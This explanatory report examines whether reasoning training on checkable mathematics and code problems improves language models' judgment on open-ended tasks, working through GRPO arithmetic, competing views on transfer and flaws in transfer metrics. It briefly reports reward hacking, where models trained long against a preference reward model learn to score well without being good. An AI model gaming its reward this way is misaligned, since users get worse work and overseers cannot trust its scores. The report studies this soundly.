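# Does training language models to reason in mathematics and code improve their judgment in other domains?

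## What reasoning training is and what the question asks

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then trains it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material to answer questions and follow instructions. Reasoning training is part of this second stage. It trains the model to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The practice problems are mostly in mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. People also use these models to draft letters, read contracts and weigh symptoms, where a program usually can't check the result. The question is whether training on checkable problems also improves a model's judgment in this other work.

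The question dates from the release of two reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, and reported that a large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) had taught the model to use its chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the method in detail, including the wording of the prompt, so it is easier to follow step by step than OpenAI's.

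### Eight attempts at one problem

The DeepSeek paper reproduces a problem in which the solver must find, for $a > 1$, the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$. The answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. Squaring twice gives a quartic equation with four real roots that add up to zero, but three of them do not satisfy the original equation, so a solver who doesn't check them will wrongly answer 0.

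Training starts from a base model, which is the model before the training under study. The model receives a fixed prompt with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The training program then draws several complete responses to the same problem. It picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the responses differ. Some end at 0, and others go back to test the roots and discard the false ones.

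An ordinary program, the checker, then extracts the final answer from each response and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. DeepSeek-AI also added a reward for using the tags properly, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning between them was sound.

The last step turns those marks into a change in the model. DeepSeek-AI used a rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

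$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose three of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \cdot 5}/8$, about 0.484. Each of the three correct responses gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29. Each of the five wrong ones gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its probabilities, to make the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (Other terms in the full formula limit how far a single update can move the model.)

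Every token in a response gets the same advantage. When a correct response wanders for a page before recovering, training therefore reinforces the wandering as well as the recovery. Presumably, training reinforces useful habits more than filler only over many problems, because those habits appear more often in rewarded responses.

The same arithmetic for other outcomes looks like this:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
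|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight responses agree, so there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem on that step. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time, for example, will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted usable updates in actual training runs and found that easy problems supplied an average of 5.26 per run, while the problems it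 labels unlearnable supplied 2.14. So most of the learning comes from problems that the model already solves some of the time.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, the advantages in the worked example become +0.625 and −0.375. The paper also objects to the original formula's division by response length, which gives a long wrong answer a milder penalty per token than a short wrong one. This may account for some of the growth in the length of chains of thought during this kind of training, which people have often taken as a sign that reasoning is developing.

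The method works in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, measured over 16 sampled responses per question.

### Worked solutions and reward models

The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In RLVR, a checker supplies the reward, whereas GRPO is a rule for turning rewards into updates, so either can be used without the other. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a learned scoring model instead of a checker. *Tulu 3* used RLVR with an older update rule, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional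 network to estimate how well a response should do. For the question about judgment, the source of the reward matters most.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward. The developer supplies a problem and a full worked solution, and training raises the probability of each token in that solution. Shao and colleagues write SFT and GRPO in a single formula. In SFT the text comes from a fixed collection and each example has a weight of 1, whereas in GRPO the model under training generates the text and the weight can be negative. With SFT on the square-root problem, the model would see one tidy derivation ending in $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$ and learn to reproduce it. The mistaken answer 0 would never appear in training, so nothing would push the model away from it. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT for R1-Zero partly because it suspected that human solutions leave out the backtracking and checking that a solver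 needs.

Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model is called distillation. DeepSeek-AI used R1 to produce several smaller reasoning models this way. This can mislead anyone reading the evidence, because two models can both write long chains of thought and both be called "reasoning models" even though one learned by trial and reward and the other by imitation.

Where no checker exists, developers usually use a reward model, which is a language model adapted to return a number for a whole response. They train it on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled, traditionally by people. To build a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the responses in each pair four times, shuffling their order because position can sway the comparison. DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear difference, matched the preferred and rejected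 responses for length across the whole set, and ended up with 66,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning then proceeds much as before, with the reward model's graded score replacing the checker's 1 or 0.

A reward model can score any kind of response, including a letter or a poem, but the score only approximates quality. With enough training against that score, a language model learns to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI saw this happen with longer training on preference rewards, and used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage. A checker for mathematics is much harder to exploit, although it too evaluates only the final answer.

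### A competition problem and a letter to a landlord

Asking a model to write a letter to a landlord is a different kind of request from the square-root problem. In this example, the tenant's boiler failed three weeks ago, and the landlord has twice promised to repair it. The tenant wants the heating back and some money off the rent, and would also like the lease renewed in the spring.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of a tenant's letter asking a landlord for a repair. One threatens to withhold rent, which may be unlawful where the tenant lives. Another is so apologetic that the landlord could safely ignore it. A third sets out every date and broken promise but leaves the request for a repair until the last line. It is hard to say which letters should get a reward of 1, because there is no reference letter to match, and if someone wrote one, a letter that differed from it in every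 sentence might be better.

A program can check parts of the job, such as whether a letter keeps to a word limit. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* include constraints of this kind, each with its own verifier. But if all eight letters keep within 300 words and mention the boiler, every reward is 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and, as in the bottom row of the table, the model learns nothing about which letter to prefer.

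The square-root problem is a verifiable task because a program can check the answer. Writing the letter is an open-ended task. It has no reference answer, so a person or another model has to assess the quality of the result. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, give essay outlines and meal plans as other examples of open-ended tasks, and point out that people routinely reason through them.

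A single subject, including mathematics, can contain both kinds of task. In contract law, a multiple-choice question is verifiable, but advice on whether to sign a particular contract mostly isn't. In mathematics, whether a proof is elegant is an open-ended question, even though its conclusion may be easy to check. Forecasts are harder to classify because they can be checked against what happens, but only later, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

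In this question, "judgment" means weighing incomplete or conflicting considerations where no checker settles the answer. The tenant's letter requires judgment because the firmness that gets a boiler repaired may hurt the chances of a lease renewal, and because important facts are missing, including the local law and the landlord's temper. Some practitioners use the word differently. In the practical handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR "teaches judgment against a program". That usage is reasonable for telling right answers from wrong ones, but it would make the answer to this question nearly obvious.

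### Three questions that are easy to run together

If a recent reasoning model writes a better letter to a landlord than a model from early 2024, that doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the improvement, because the comparison mixes three separate questions.

A separate question is whether newer models are better overall. They may well be, for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics: more or better text in the first round of training, a larger network, or more examples of good letters. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained on writing and on preferences. A developer deciding what to train on next needs to know which of these changes helped, though someone choosing a model to write letters does not.

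Another question is whether longer reasoning at the time of answering helps. A clean test varies how much one model writes before it answers, without changing its weights. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a puzzle benchmark for AI systems, notes that o1 uses chain of thought both in training and when it answers, so comparing o1 with a model that answers immediately can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer reasoning.

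Bhaskar and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning before a response separately from the effect of training on mathematics. They trained matched pairs of models on ordinary user requests and used a reward model to score the responses. One model in each pair wrote a chain of thought before its response and the other did not. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests with scores from −100 to 100, the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reasoned first scored 50.4, and the version that did not scored 42.0. This is good evidence that reasoning before a response can help with everyday requests, at least for a model trained to do it. The result provides no evidence that practice on mathematics helps, because neither model got its reward from a mathematics checker.

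The remaining question is whether the training transfers, meaning that it changes performance on tasks unlike those in the training. Testing this requires two copies of the same base model, one trained on mathematics or code and one not, with everything else as equal as possible. A third copy, trained on other material, helps show whether any gain depends on the mathematics or code, or would have followed from almost any further training.

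Even then, the cause of a difference can be hard to identify. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?* that the usual comparison, between a model trained on mathematics with a checker and one trained on conversation with a reward model, changes both the problems and the reward. If the second model writes better letters, either change could be the reason. The paper's experiments vary the problems and the reward separately, giving every run 5,000 prompts and the same optimizer. One run, for instance, trains on competition problems but ignores the reference answers and uses a reward model to score the whole solution. If that run improves at conversation and a run on the same problems with a checker does not, the difference must come from the reward.

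## Three views on how far the gains carry

People who build and study reasoning models hold three views on transfer. Some think that practice on mathematics and code builds a general reasoning skill, which improves other work too. Others think the gains are limited to problems similar to the ones practiced. A more recent view is that training mostly changes which existing strategies a model uses, so its other work may get better or worse.

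### Reasoning as a general skill

On the square-root problem, a good solver tries an approach, tests the roots and goes back when one fails. Lawyers do something similar when they test a reading of one clause against the rest of a contract, as do doctors when they ask which symptom a diagnosis leaves unexplained. If these are all one skill, a developer can train it wherever feedback is easy to get and expect better work everywhere. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that conclusion but accepts part of the premise. In a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that training against automatic checkers leads models to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they work things out, without being shown how.

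Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller argument in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compares reinforcement learning with the early history of next-token training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of text (fan fiction, as he remembers it) and did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and did generalize. Amodei recalls giving the model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. As developers extend reinforcement learning from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, he expects it to generalize too.

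This argument depends mainly on the breadth of training. Competition mathematics alone corresponds to the fan fiction, so Amodei could accept that a model trained only on mathematics writes no better letters and still expect a broader mixture to succeed. He also said that "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," but he gave no measurements for this in that exchange, and his company sells the models in question. He had a little doubt about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, where skills learned from checkable work might carry over only partly.

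One commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), mostly agrees with him but expects weaker results on tasks unlike those used in training. It adds that more work is checkable than people tend to assume if the parts of a job are considered separately. For example, people may disagree about whether a contract is worth signing, but a program can check whether its dates are consistent.

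OpenAI's Deep Research tool searches the web and writes long reports, which are hard to score as right or wrong. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls the tool's success an "existence proof" that reasoning models can do well without easily verifiable rewards. That success is good evidence that these models are useful outside mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence that training on mathematics made them so, because OpenAI could also have trained the tool on research tasks.

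Brown's colleagues Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu worked with him on an experimental model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei says that mathematics is a good proving ground because readers can usually agree on whether a proof is correct but would disagree about a poem. The team used general methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math". Wei would also like to see two of the model's behaviors in other domains. It did not attempt to answer the one problem it could not solve, and its proofs stayed coherent over five to ten pages.

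In these statements, the OpenAI team is mostly talking about general training methods rather than general skills. A developer could use the same method on proofs and then on contracts, even if practising only on proofs did not make a model better at reading contracts. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a choice of general-purpose reinforcement learning over formal verification tools, and in a thread that Willison reproduces, Brown credits new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. In the announcement reposted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei says that progress on proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. If a simple checker was not enough for proofs, there is less reason to expect one to be enough for training a model to write a letter to a landlord.

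### Gains that stay close to the practice problems

One argument that the gains are narrow is that a checker marks only the final answer, so the reward does not train the model to be clear or tactful. The model could even become less clear and tactful, because the same weights produce its algebra and the letters it writes. An update that improves the algebra can also make the letters worse, and nothing in the reward would correct this.

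Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a model can practise. In a November 2025 essay, which Willison excerpts, he says a model can practise a task only if it can start the task afresh, make many attempts and have each attempt rewarded automatically. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. For tasks that can't be verified, he writes in the fuller text that MarketNews reposted, developers must rely on imitation or on the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". He thinks this is why models have advanced quickly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work and in tasks that need context and common sense.

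In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy argues that benchmarks are almost by construction verifiable, so laboratories can train on tasks very close to them. If he is right, benchmark scores are a poor guide to transfer. A higher score on a legal benchmark, for example, may come from practice on similar questions, with little transfer from mathematics.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, argue that how far the gains carry depends on the kind of reasoning a task needs. In their terms, structured reasoning follows deterministic logical steps in a precise notation, as in mathematics and code. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and relies on broad knowledge and interpretation, often with incomplete or conflicting evidence, as in questions about law and finance. Unstructured reasoning is close to what this report means by "judgment", although the benchmarks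 they use have fixed answers. They found that gains carried between mathematics and code but not from either to the unstructured subjects.

Bhaskar and colleagues agree that reasoning learned from a checker transfers poorly to open-ended tasks. But after their own success with a reward model, they object to using the checker as the only source of reward, not to using reasoning for those tasks.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, doubts the general-skill view because AI companies spend money building practice environments that teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel (Patel, 2025). If models generalized the way people do, he argues, this would be unnecessary. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of recognizing macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides prepared in one particular laboratory. A human worker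 learns this on the job, and nobody has to design a new training program for the next laboratory. "Every day, you have to do a hundred things that require judgment," he writes, and they differ from one day to the next.

Amodei replies that Anthropic wants enough variety in its environments for the model to generalize, and does not build them to cover every skill, just as nobody collects web text to cover every possible sentence. So the spending is compatible with both views. Telling them apart would take a test on tasks that no environment resembles.

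In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel later described the laboratories' view that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. He accepts that the training has produced models that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem, but he has doubts about work that can't be repeated. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once, but they can't fight the same court case a thousand times to find out which argument won it. He also cites a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skills don't transfer from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would they transfer from office exercises to running a business? He admits that he may be reading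 too much into the remark, and he calls the matter an open empirical question.

### The same strategies in different proportions

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a base model can usually approach a problem in several ways. They define a strategy by how a response represents the problem and the main idea it uses to solve it. For example, deriving a result by algebra and searching through every possibility are different strategies, even when they produce the same number. In their account, training with a checker makes the strategies that succeed on the practice problems more likely, and the model then favors the same strategies on other tasks, whether or not they suit those tasks.

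Suppose a tenant asks a model whether to sign a new lease. The model could check the lease clause by clause for contradictions, or it could start from the tenant's plans and ask which terms matter most to someone who may move in six months. Training on mathematics might well make the clause-by-clause check more common, since exhaustive checking often works well there. That habit would help if two clauses conflict, but it could make the advice worse if the lease is consistent and still a bad bargain for this tenant.

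This explanation can account for a model becoming both more reliable and narrower. Cheng and colleagues often found that a trained model solved more problems on the first attempt, but that the base model solved more when both had very many attempts. This could happen if training makes the usual successful strategies more common and the rare ones that a few problems need even rarer. On some tasks where the base model hardly ever succeeded, training increased the number of problems solved even with many attempts, which could happen if it made a rare but successful strategy more common.

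The evidence leaves open whether training adds new strategies. The trained model sometimes used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's sampled responses to the same question, but the sample was small, and the base model might have used that strategy in a larger one. The explanation can also be made to fit any result, because a researcher can attribute a gain to training having strengthened the right strategies and a loss to its having suppressed them. To make a prediction, the researcher has to identify the strategies a task needs before testing the trained model on it.

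### Where the predictions differ

The people who hold these views rarely set their predictions side by side, but most of the predictions follow from the reasons above.

On the general-skill view, reinforcement learning should work better than imitation of worked solutions, because a model that makes its own mistakes gets practice in recovering from them. If the gains are narrow, the choice of method matters less, since either should improve performance on tasks that resemble the training problems and do little for the rest. Cheng and colleagues expect imitation to do more damage, because it strengthens only the strategies in the teacher's solutions, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that reaches a correct answer. The damage should be worst when the teacher's habits differ most from the student's.

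The views differ more in their predictions for tasks less like those used in training. If training builds a general skill, the gains should shrink gradually as tasks become less like mathematics, and broader practice should extend them further. Hu and colleagues' account implies that the gains drop where tasks begin to require unstructured rather than structured reasoning. For Cheng and colleagues, a task's subject is a poor measure of its similarity to the training tasks, so performance could improve on a legal question and decline on a programming problem, depending on the strategies each requires.

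A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* suggests measuring the distance between two kinds of task by how much more practice a model needs on one to match direct practice on the other. The commenter guesses that a model would need three to ten times as much practice on olympiad problems to match direct practice on a nearby judgment, such as which of two proofs is clearer. Developers can get checkable problems cheaply, so they could accept a factor of ten, but no amount of practice would make up for skills that don't carry over at all. The commenter also distinguishes the general strength of transfer in reinforcement learning from a special barrier between tasks a program can check and tasks it can't. Weak transfer from mathematics to law would not by itself show that such a barrier exists, because transfer between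 two distant checkable subjects might be just as weak.

Yin and colleagues test these views another way, by changing the reward while keeping the problems fixed. If the skill is general, training with a checker should be enough to improve the reasoning behind a letter, even if the tone needs separate training. On the narrow view, a reward for the whole response should improve conversation more than a checker does, even when both are used on the same mathematics problems. On the strategy account, a new reward matters to the extent that it favors different strategies, so the change should be visible in how the model approaches a task as well as in its score.

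The views also differ on whether longer reasoning helps. Hsu told Scientific American that letting the Olympiad model work for hours brought surprising gains. If checking and revision are useful everywhere, extra time should also help with legal advice. On the narrow view, it could help only where training has rewarded reasoning for producing good advice. If the choice of strategy is what matters, length alone is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because a model that starts with the wrong analysis of a lease may just produce more of it.

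The last disagreement concerns what else differs between the models being compared. On the general-skill view, an advantage in open-ended work should survive when two models differ only in their practice on checkable tasks. In Amodei's version, the advantage should also grow as those tasks become more varied. If gains are narrow, most of the advantage should disappear once nothing in the training resembles the test. Hu and colleagues point out that released reasoning models usually learn from several subjects at once. According to the summary of an April 2026 talk that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy now also explains uneven progress by how much attention developers give a task in training, which also differs between products. In Cheng and colleagues' account, the result depends on the base model too. They trained two base models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one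 improved while the other got worse. Even a carefully controlled experiment on a single base model could therefore support either of the other two views by accident.

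## How transfer is measured

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of legal questions correctly before training on mathematics and 44% afterwards. The gain is four percentage points, or 10% of the starting score. Either description is fine for a single test, but a researcher who averages the gains from a dozen tests has to pick one, and the choice can determine whether the training appears to transfer.

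### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, chose the relative gain. For each benchmark in a group, they take the change in score as a fraction of the starting score, and then they average these fractions:

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{a_i - b_i}{b_i}$$

Here $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores on benchmark $i$ before and after training, and $k$ is the number of benchmarks in the group. The Transferability Index is this average divided by the same average for mathematics, as a percentage. If a model improves in mathematics, an index of 50% means its scores elsewhere rose half as much in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell.

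The paper uses three groups of four benchmarks: mathematics, "other reasoning" (science, code, planning and healthcare exams) and "non-reasoning". The last group covers questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), instructions that a program can verify (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval). All of these have checkable answers, so even a high index is only indirect evidence of improvement on tasks without them, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

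The calculation for a model that Huan and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on mathematics looks like this:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics, average** | | | **1.76** |
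| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.01 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.14 |
| **Non-reasoning, average** | | | **0.52** |

Dividing the non-reasoning average, 0.52, by the mathematics average, 1.76, gives an index of about 29%, which matches the published figure. But CoQA supplies 88% of the non-reasoning gain. Without it, the non-reasoning average falls to 0.08 and the index to about 5%. Nine-tenths of the mathematics average comes from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each. Dropping those and keeping CoQA would raise the index to about 155%. The index depends so heavily on the choice of benchmarks that it is weak evidence on its own.

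Dividing by the gain in mathematics causes a separate problem, because a small gain inflates the index. Huan and colleagues also trained two models from the same base by supervised fine-tuning, one on solutions with long reasoning and one on solutions without it. The second model's average relative gain in mathematics was only 0.18, and its index for other reasoning was +741.5%. All of that came from the planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7 and the trained model 69.3. The trained model got slightly worse on the other three benchmarks taken together.

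| Model | Relative gain, mathematics | Relative gain, other reasoning | Index from the formula | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 1.48 | 83.9% | 15.0% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 1.57 | 1.35 | 85.7% | −0.5% |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 0.18 | 1.34 | 741.5% | −24.9% |

The small divisor also distorts losses. On the non-reasoning tasks, the model trained on long reasoning lost more than the other SFT model (an average relative change of −0.65 against −0.45). Yet its index looks six times better, at −41% against −250%, because it improved more in mathematics. The losses themselves are a better measure of how much damage the training did.

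Two published values don't follow from the paper's definition. For other reasoning, the paper gives 79.6% for the reinforcement learning model and 68.6% for the SFT model with long reasoning, where the formula gives 83.9% and 85.7%. The published numbers are exactly what comes from averaging gains in percentage points, so the table seems to mix two calculations. The difference is small for the first model, but it reverses the order of the two. (The same table gives the reinforcement learning model an average score of 60.0 on these four benchmarks, although the individual scores average 51.0.)

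The relative gain is undefined when the base score is zero. One small model in the survey, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, started from zero on both AIME tests. Its published non-reasoning index of +104.5%, the highest in the survey, can be reproduced only by excluding those tests from the mathematics average. The index comes mostly from gains on CoQA, where the score rose from 0.3 to 1.3, and HaluEval, where it rose from 1.1 to 2.1. The model got slightly worse on the other two non-reasoning tests.

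The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gives more emphasis to whether a model learns from text it generated itself, but mentions no change to the index.

### Pooled accuracy and the odds ratio

Hu and colleagues avoid dividing by the base score. Their first measure is a pooled accuracy difference, which weights the change on each benchmark by the number of answers the model gave. Their second is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5. For a trained model with accuracy $A_t$ on benchmark $t$, and a base model with accuracy $B_t$, the combined ratio over several benchmarks is

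$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t n_t A_t (1-B_t)}{\sum_t n_t B_t (1-A_t)}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of questions times the number of runs. A value above 1 means improvement, and a value below 1 means decline.

Suppose a model goes from 60% to 63% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, and from 2% to 6% on another with 100. The relative gains are 5% and 200%, so their simple average is over 100%, which makes a modest improvement look like a doubling. The pooled difference is (1,000 × 3 + 100 × 4)/1,100, or about 3.1 percentage points. The pooled odds ratio is (252 + 5.88)/(222 + 1.88), or about 1.15. The small benchmark's own odds ratio is 3.1, but it has little effect on the pooled ratio.

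This is a better summary for most purposes, but a large benchmark can outweigh several small ones, whether or not it is more relevant to the question. Running a benchmark repeatedly also increases its weight. Hu and colleagues ran AIME 2024 sixteen times, so its 30 problems count as 480 answers, almost as many as the 500 from MATH-500, which they ran once. Repetition reduces the noise from random sampling, but the test still covers only 30 problems.

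An extreme value can also distort the average of odds ratios across models. For tasks outside the training domain, Hu and colleagues report a mean odds ratio of 1.32 over 18 models, which suggests improvement, but a mean accuracy change of −3.19 points, which suggests decline. The conflict comes from one model with a ratio of 8.50. The mean of the other 17 is 0.90. In a geometric mean, doubling the odds in one model cancels halving them in another. The geometric mean of all 18 ratios is 0.92, which agrees with the fall in accuracy.

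Neither measure shows which answers changed. A model that scores 60% before and after training may have kept every answer, or it may have lost a hundred correct answers and gained a hundred others. If the lost answers concern drug interactions and the new ones concern tax law, the model has become less reliable for a doctor even though its average is the same. Counting questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right would show such changes, though some answers will flip by chance whenever a model samples its responses.

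### Very low scores and answer formats

A program that grades a multiple-choice test has to find the model's choice in its response. If the program looks for a single letter and the model writes three paragraphs ending with "so the second option seems best", the program may mark the response wrong even if that option is correct. Base models are especially prone to this because pretraining taught them to continue text rather than to answer in a set format. Reasoning training gives them a lot of practice at putting a final answer where a grading program can find it.

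Comparing scores with chance can reveal grading problems. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, one of the starting models in Hu and colleagues' study scored 3.26%. Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right if the three were equally common. A model would need considerable medical knowledge to pick wrong answers that consistently, so the grader probably couldn't read most of its answers. The base score of 10.7% on ACPBench may have the same cause, because random guessing would score 20% even with five options per question.

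CoQA, which accounted for most of the 29% in the worked example, also looks like a doubtful measure of transfer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model already trained to follow instructions, scored 80.0% on MATH500 but only 9.4% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given. A model that can solve competition math problems can presumably find a name in a paragraph. If the grader expects a short phrase and the model replies in full sentences, learning to answer briefly would raise its score without improving its understanding.

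The same uncertainty affects apparent losses. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights. Huan and colleagues report that it scored 70.7% on HaluEval without one and 5.5% with one. Random guessing would score about 50% on this two-way choice, so poor judgment can't plausibly explain the 5.5%. The two SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3% on the same test, so at least part of the loss that the index attributes to their training may come from how they present their answers.

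Some format failures do matter to users, however. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model with long reasoning for a resignation email, it repeated itself for over 3,000 tokens about the order of the email's parts. The printed response breaks off without an email, so changing the grading program would not make it acceptable.

Hu and colleagues excluded purely pretrained base models from their main selection because such models may not follow basic instructions. They then added the Absolute Zero Reasoner family, which was trained from models without instruction tuning. Two of its members have the largest in-domain gains in the study, 30.1 and 25.0 points. Excluding them lowers the average in-domain gain from 2.9 points to about −0.2 across the remaining 16 models. Better formatting could explain part of those two gains, but probably not all, because one of the two models also lost 23 points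 outside its training domain and a smaller member of the family got worse within its training domain.

An evaluator can separate format from reasoning by recording how many answers the grader could read. Suppose a base model gives 15 readable answers to 100 questions and gets 12 right, while the trained model gives 60 readable answers and gets 45 right. Accuracy rises from 12% to 45%, but among readable answers it falls from 80% to 75%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the base model may have answered readably only when the question was easy. For a stronger check, the evaluator can show the base model a few examples of the expected format, or have a person extract its answers, and then measure how much of the gap remains. The evaluator can also train a third model with a reward for format alone. Any gain by that model isn't evidence that practice in mathematics improves judgment,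 because the model was never rewarded for correct answers.

### Judging open-ended work

The tenant's letter has no answer to extract, so the evaluator usually shows a model judge two letters, one written by the model before training and one after, and asks which is better. The judge may prefer whichever letter comes first, so the evaluator should present each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

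Length is harder to deal with, because reasoning training can make responses longer and judges may mistake length for thoroughness. Suppose the trained model wins 61 of 100 comparisons. In 70 of them its letter is much longer, and it wins 49 of those. In the other 30 the letters are about equally long, and it wins only 12, or 40%. With more data, an evaluator can fit a statistical model that predicts the verdict from differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, then use it to estimate how often the trained model would win if those differences were zero.

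Controlling for length can remove some of a response's real advantage along with the padding. A letter that gives the date of each broken promise will be longer than one that doesn't, and the dates help make it persuasive. It makes sense to publish the win rate both with and without the control. If the advantage appears only without the control, someone has to read the letters to find out whether the extra text is useful.

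A judge also needs to be independent of the training. If it favors the same style of writing that the reward model rewarded, the language model may score higher only because it learned that style, and reward hacking would be mistaken for progress.

The usual check compares the judge's verdicts with those of experts who read the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which letter. Raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally likely verdicts, 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.4. But if two housing lawyers also agree 70% of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect much higher agreement from the judge.

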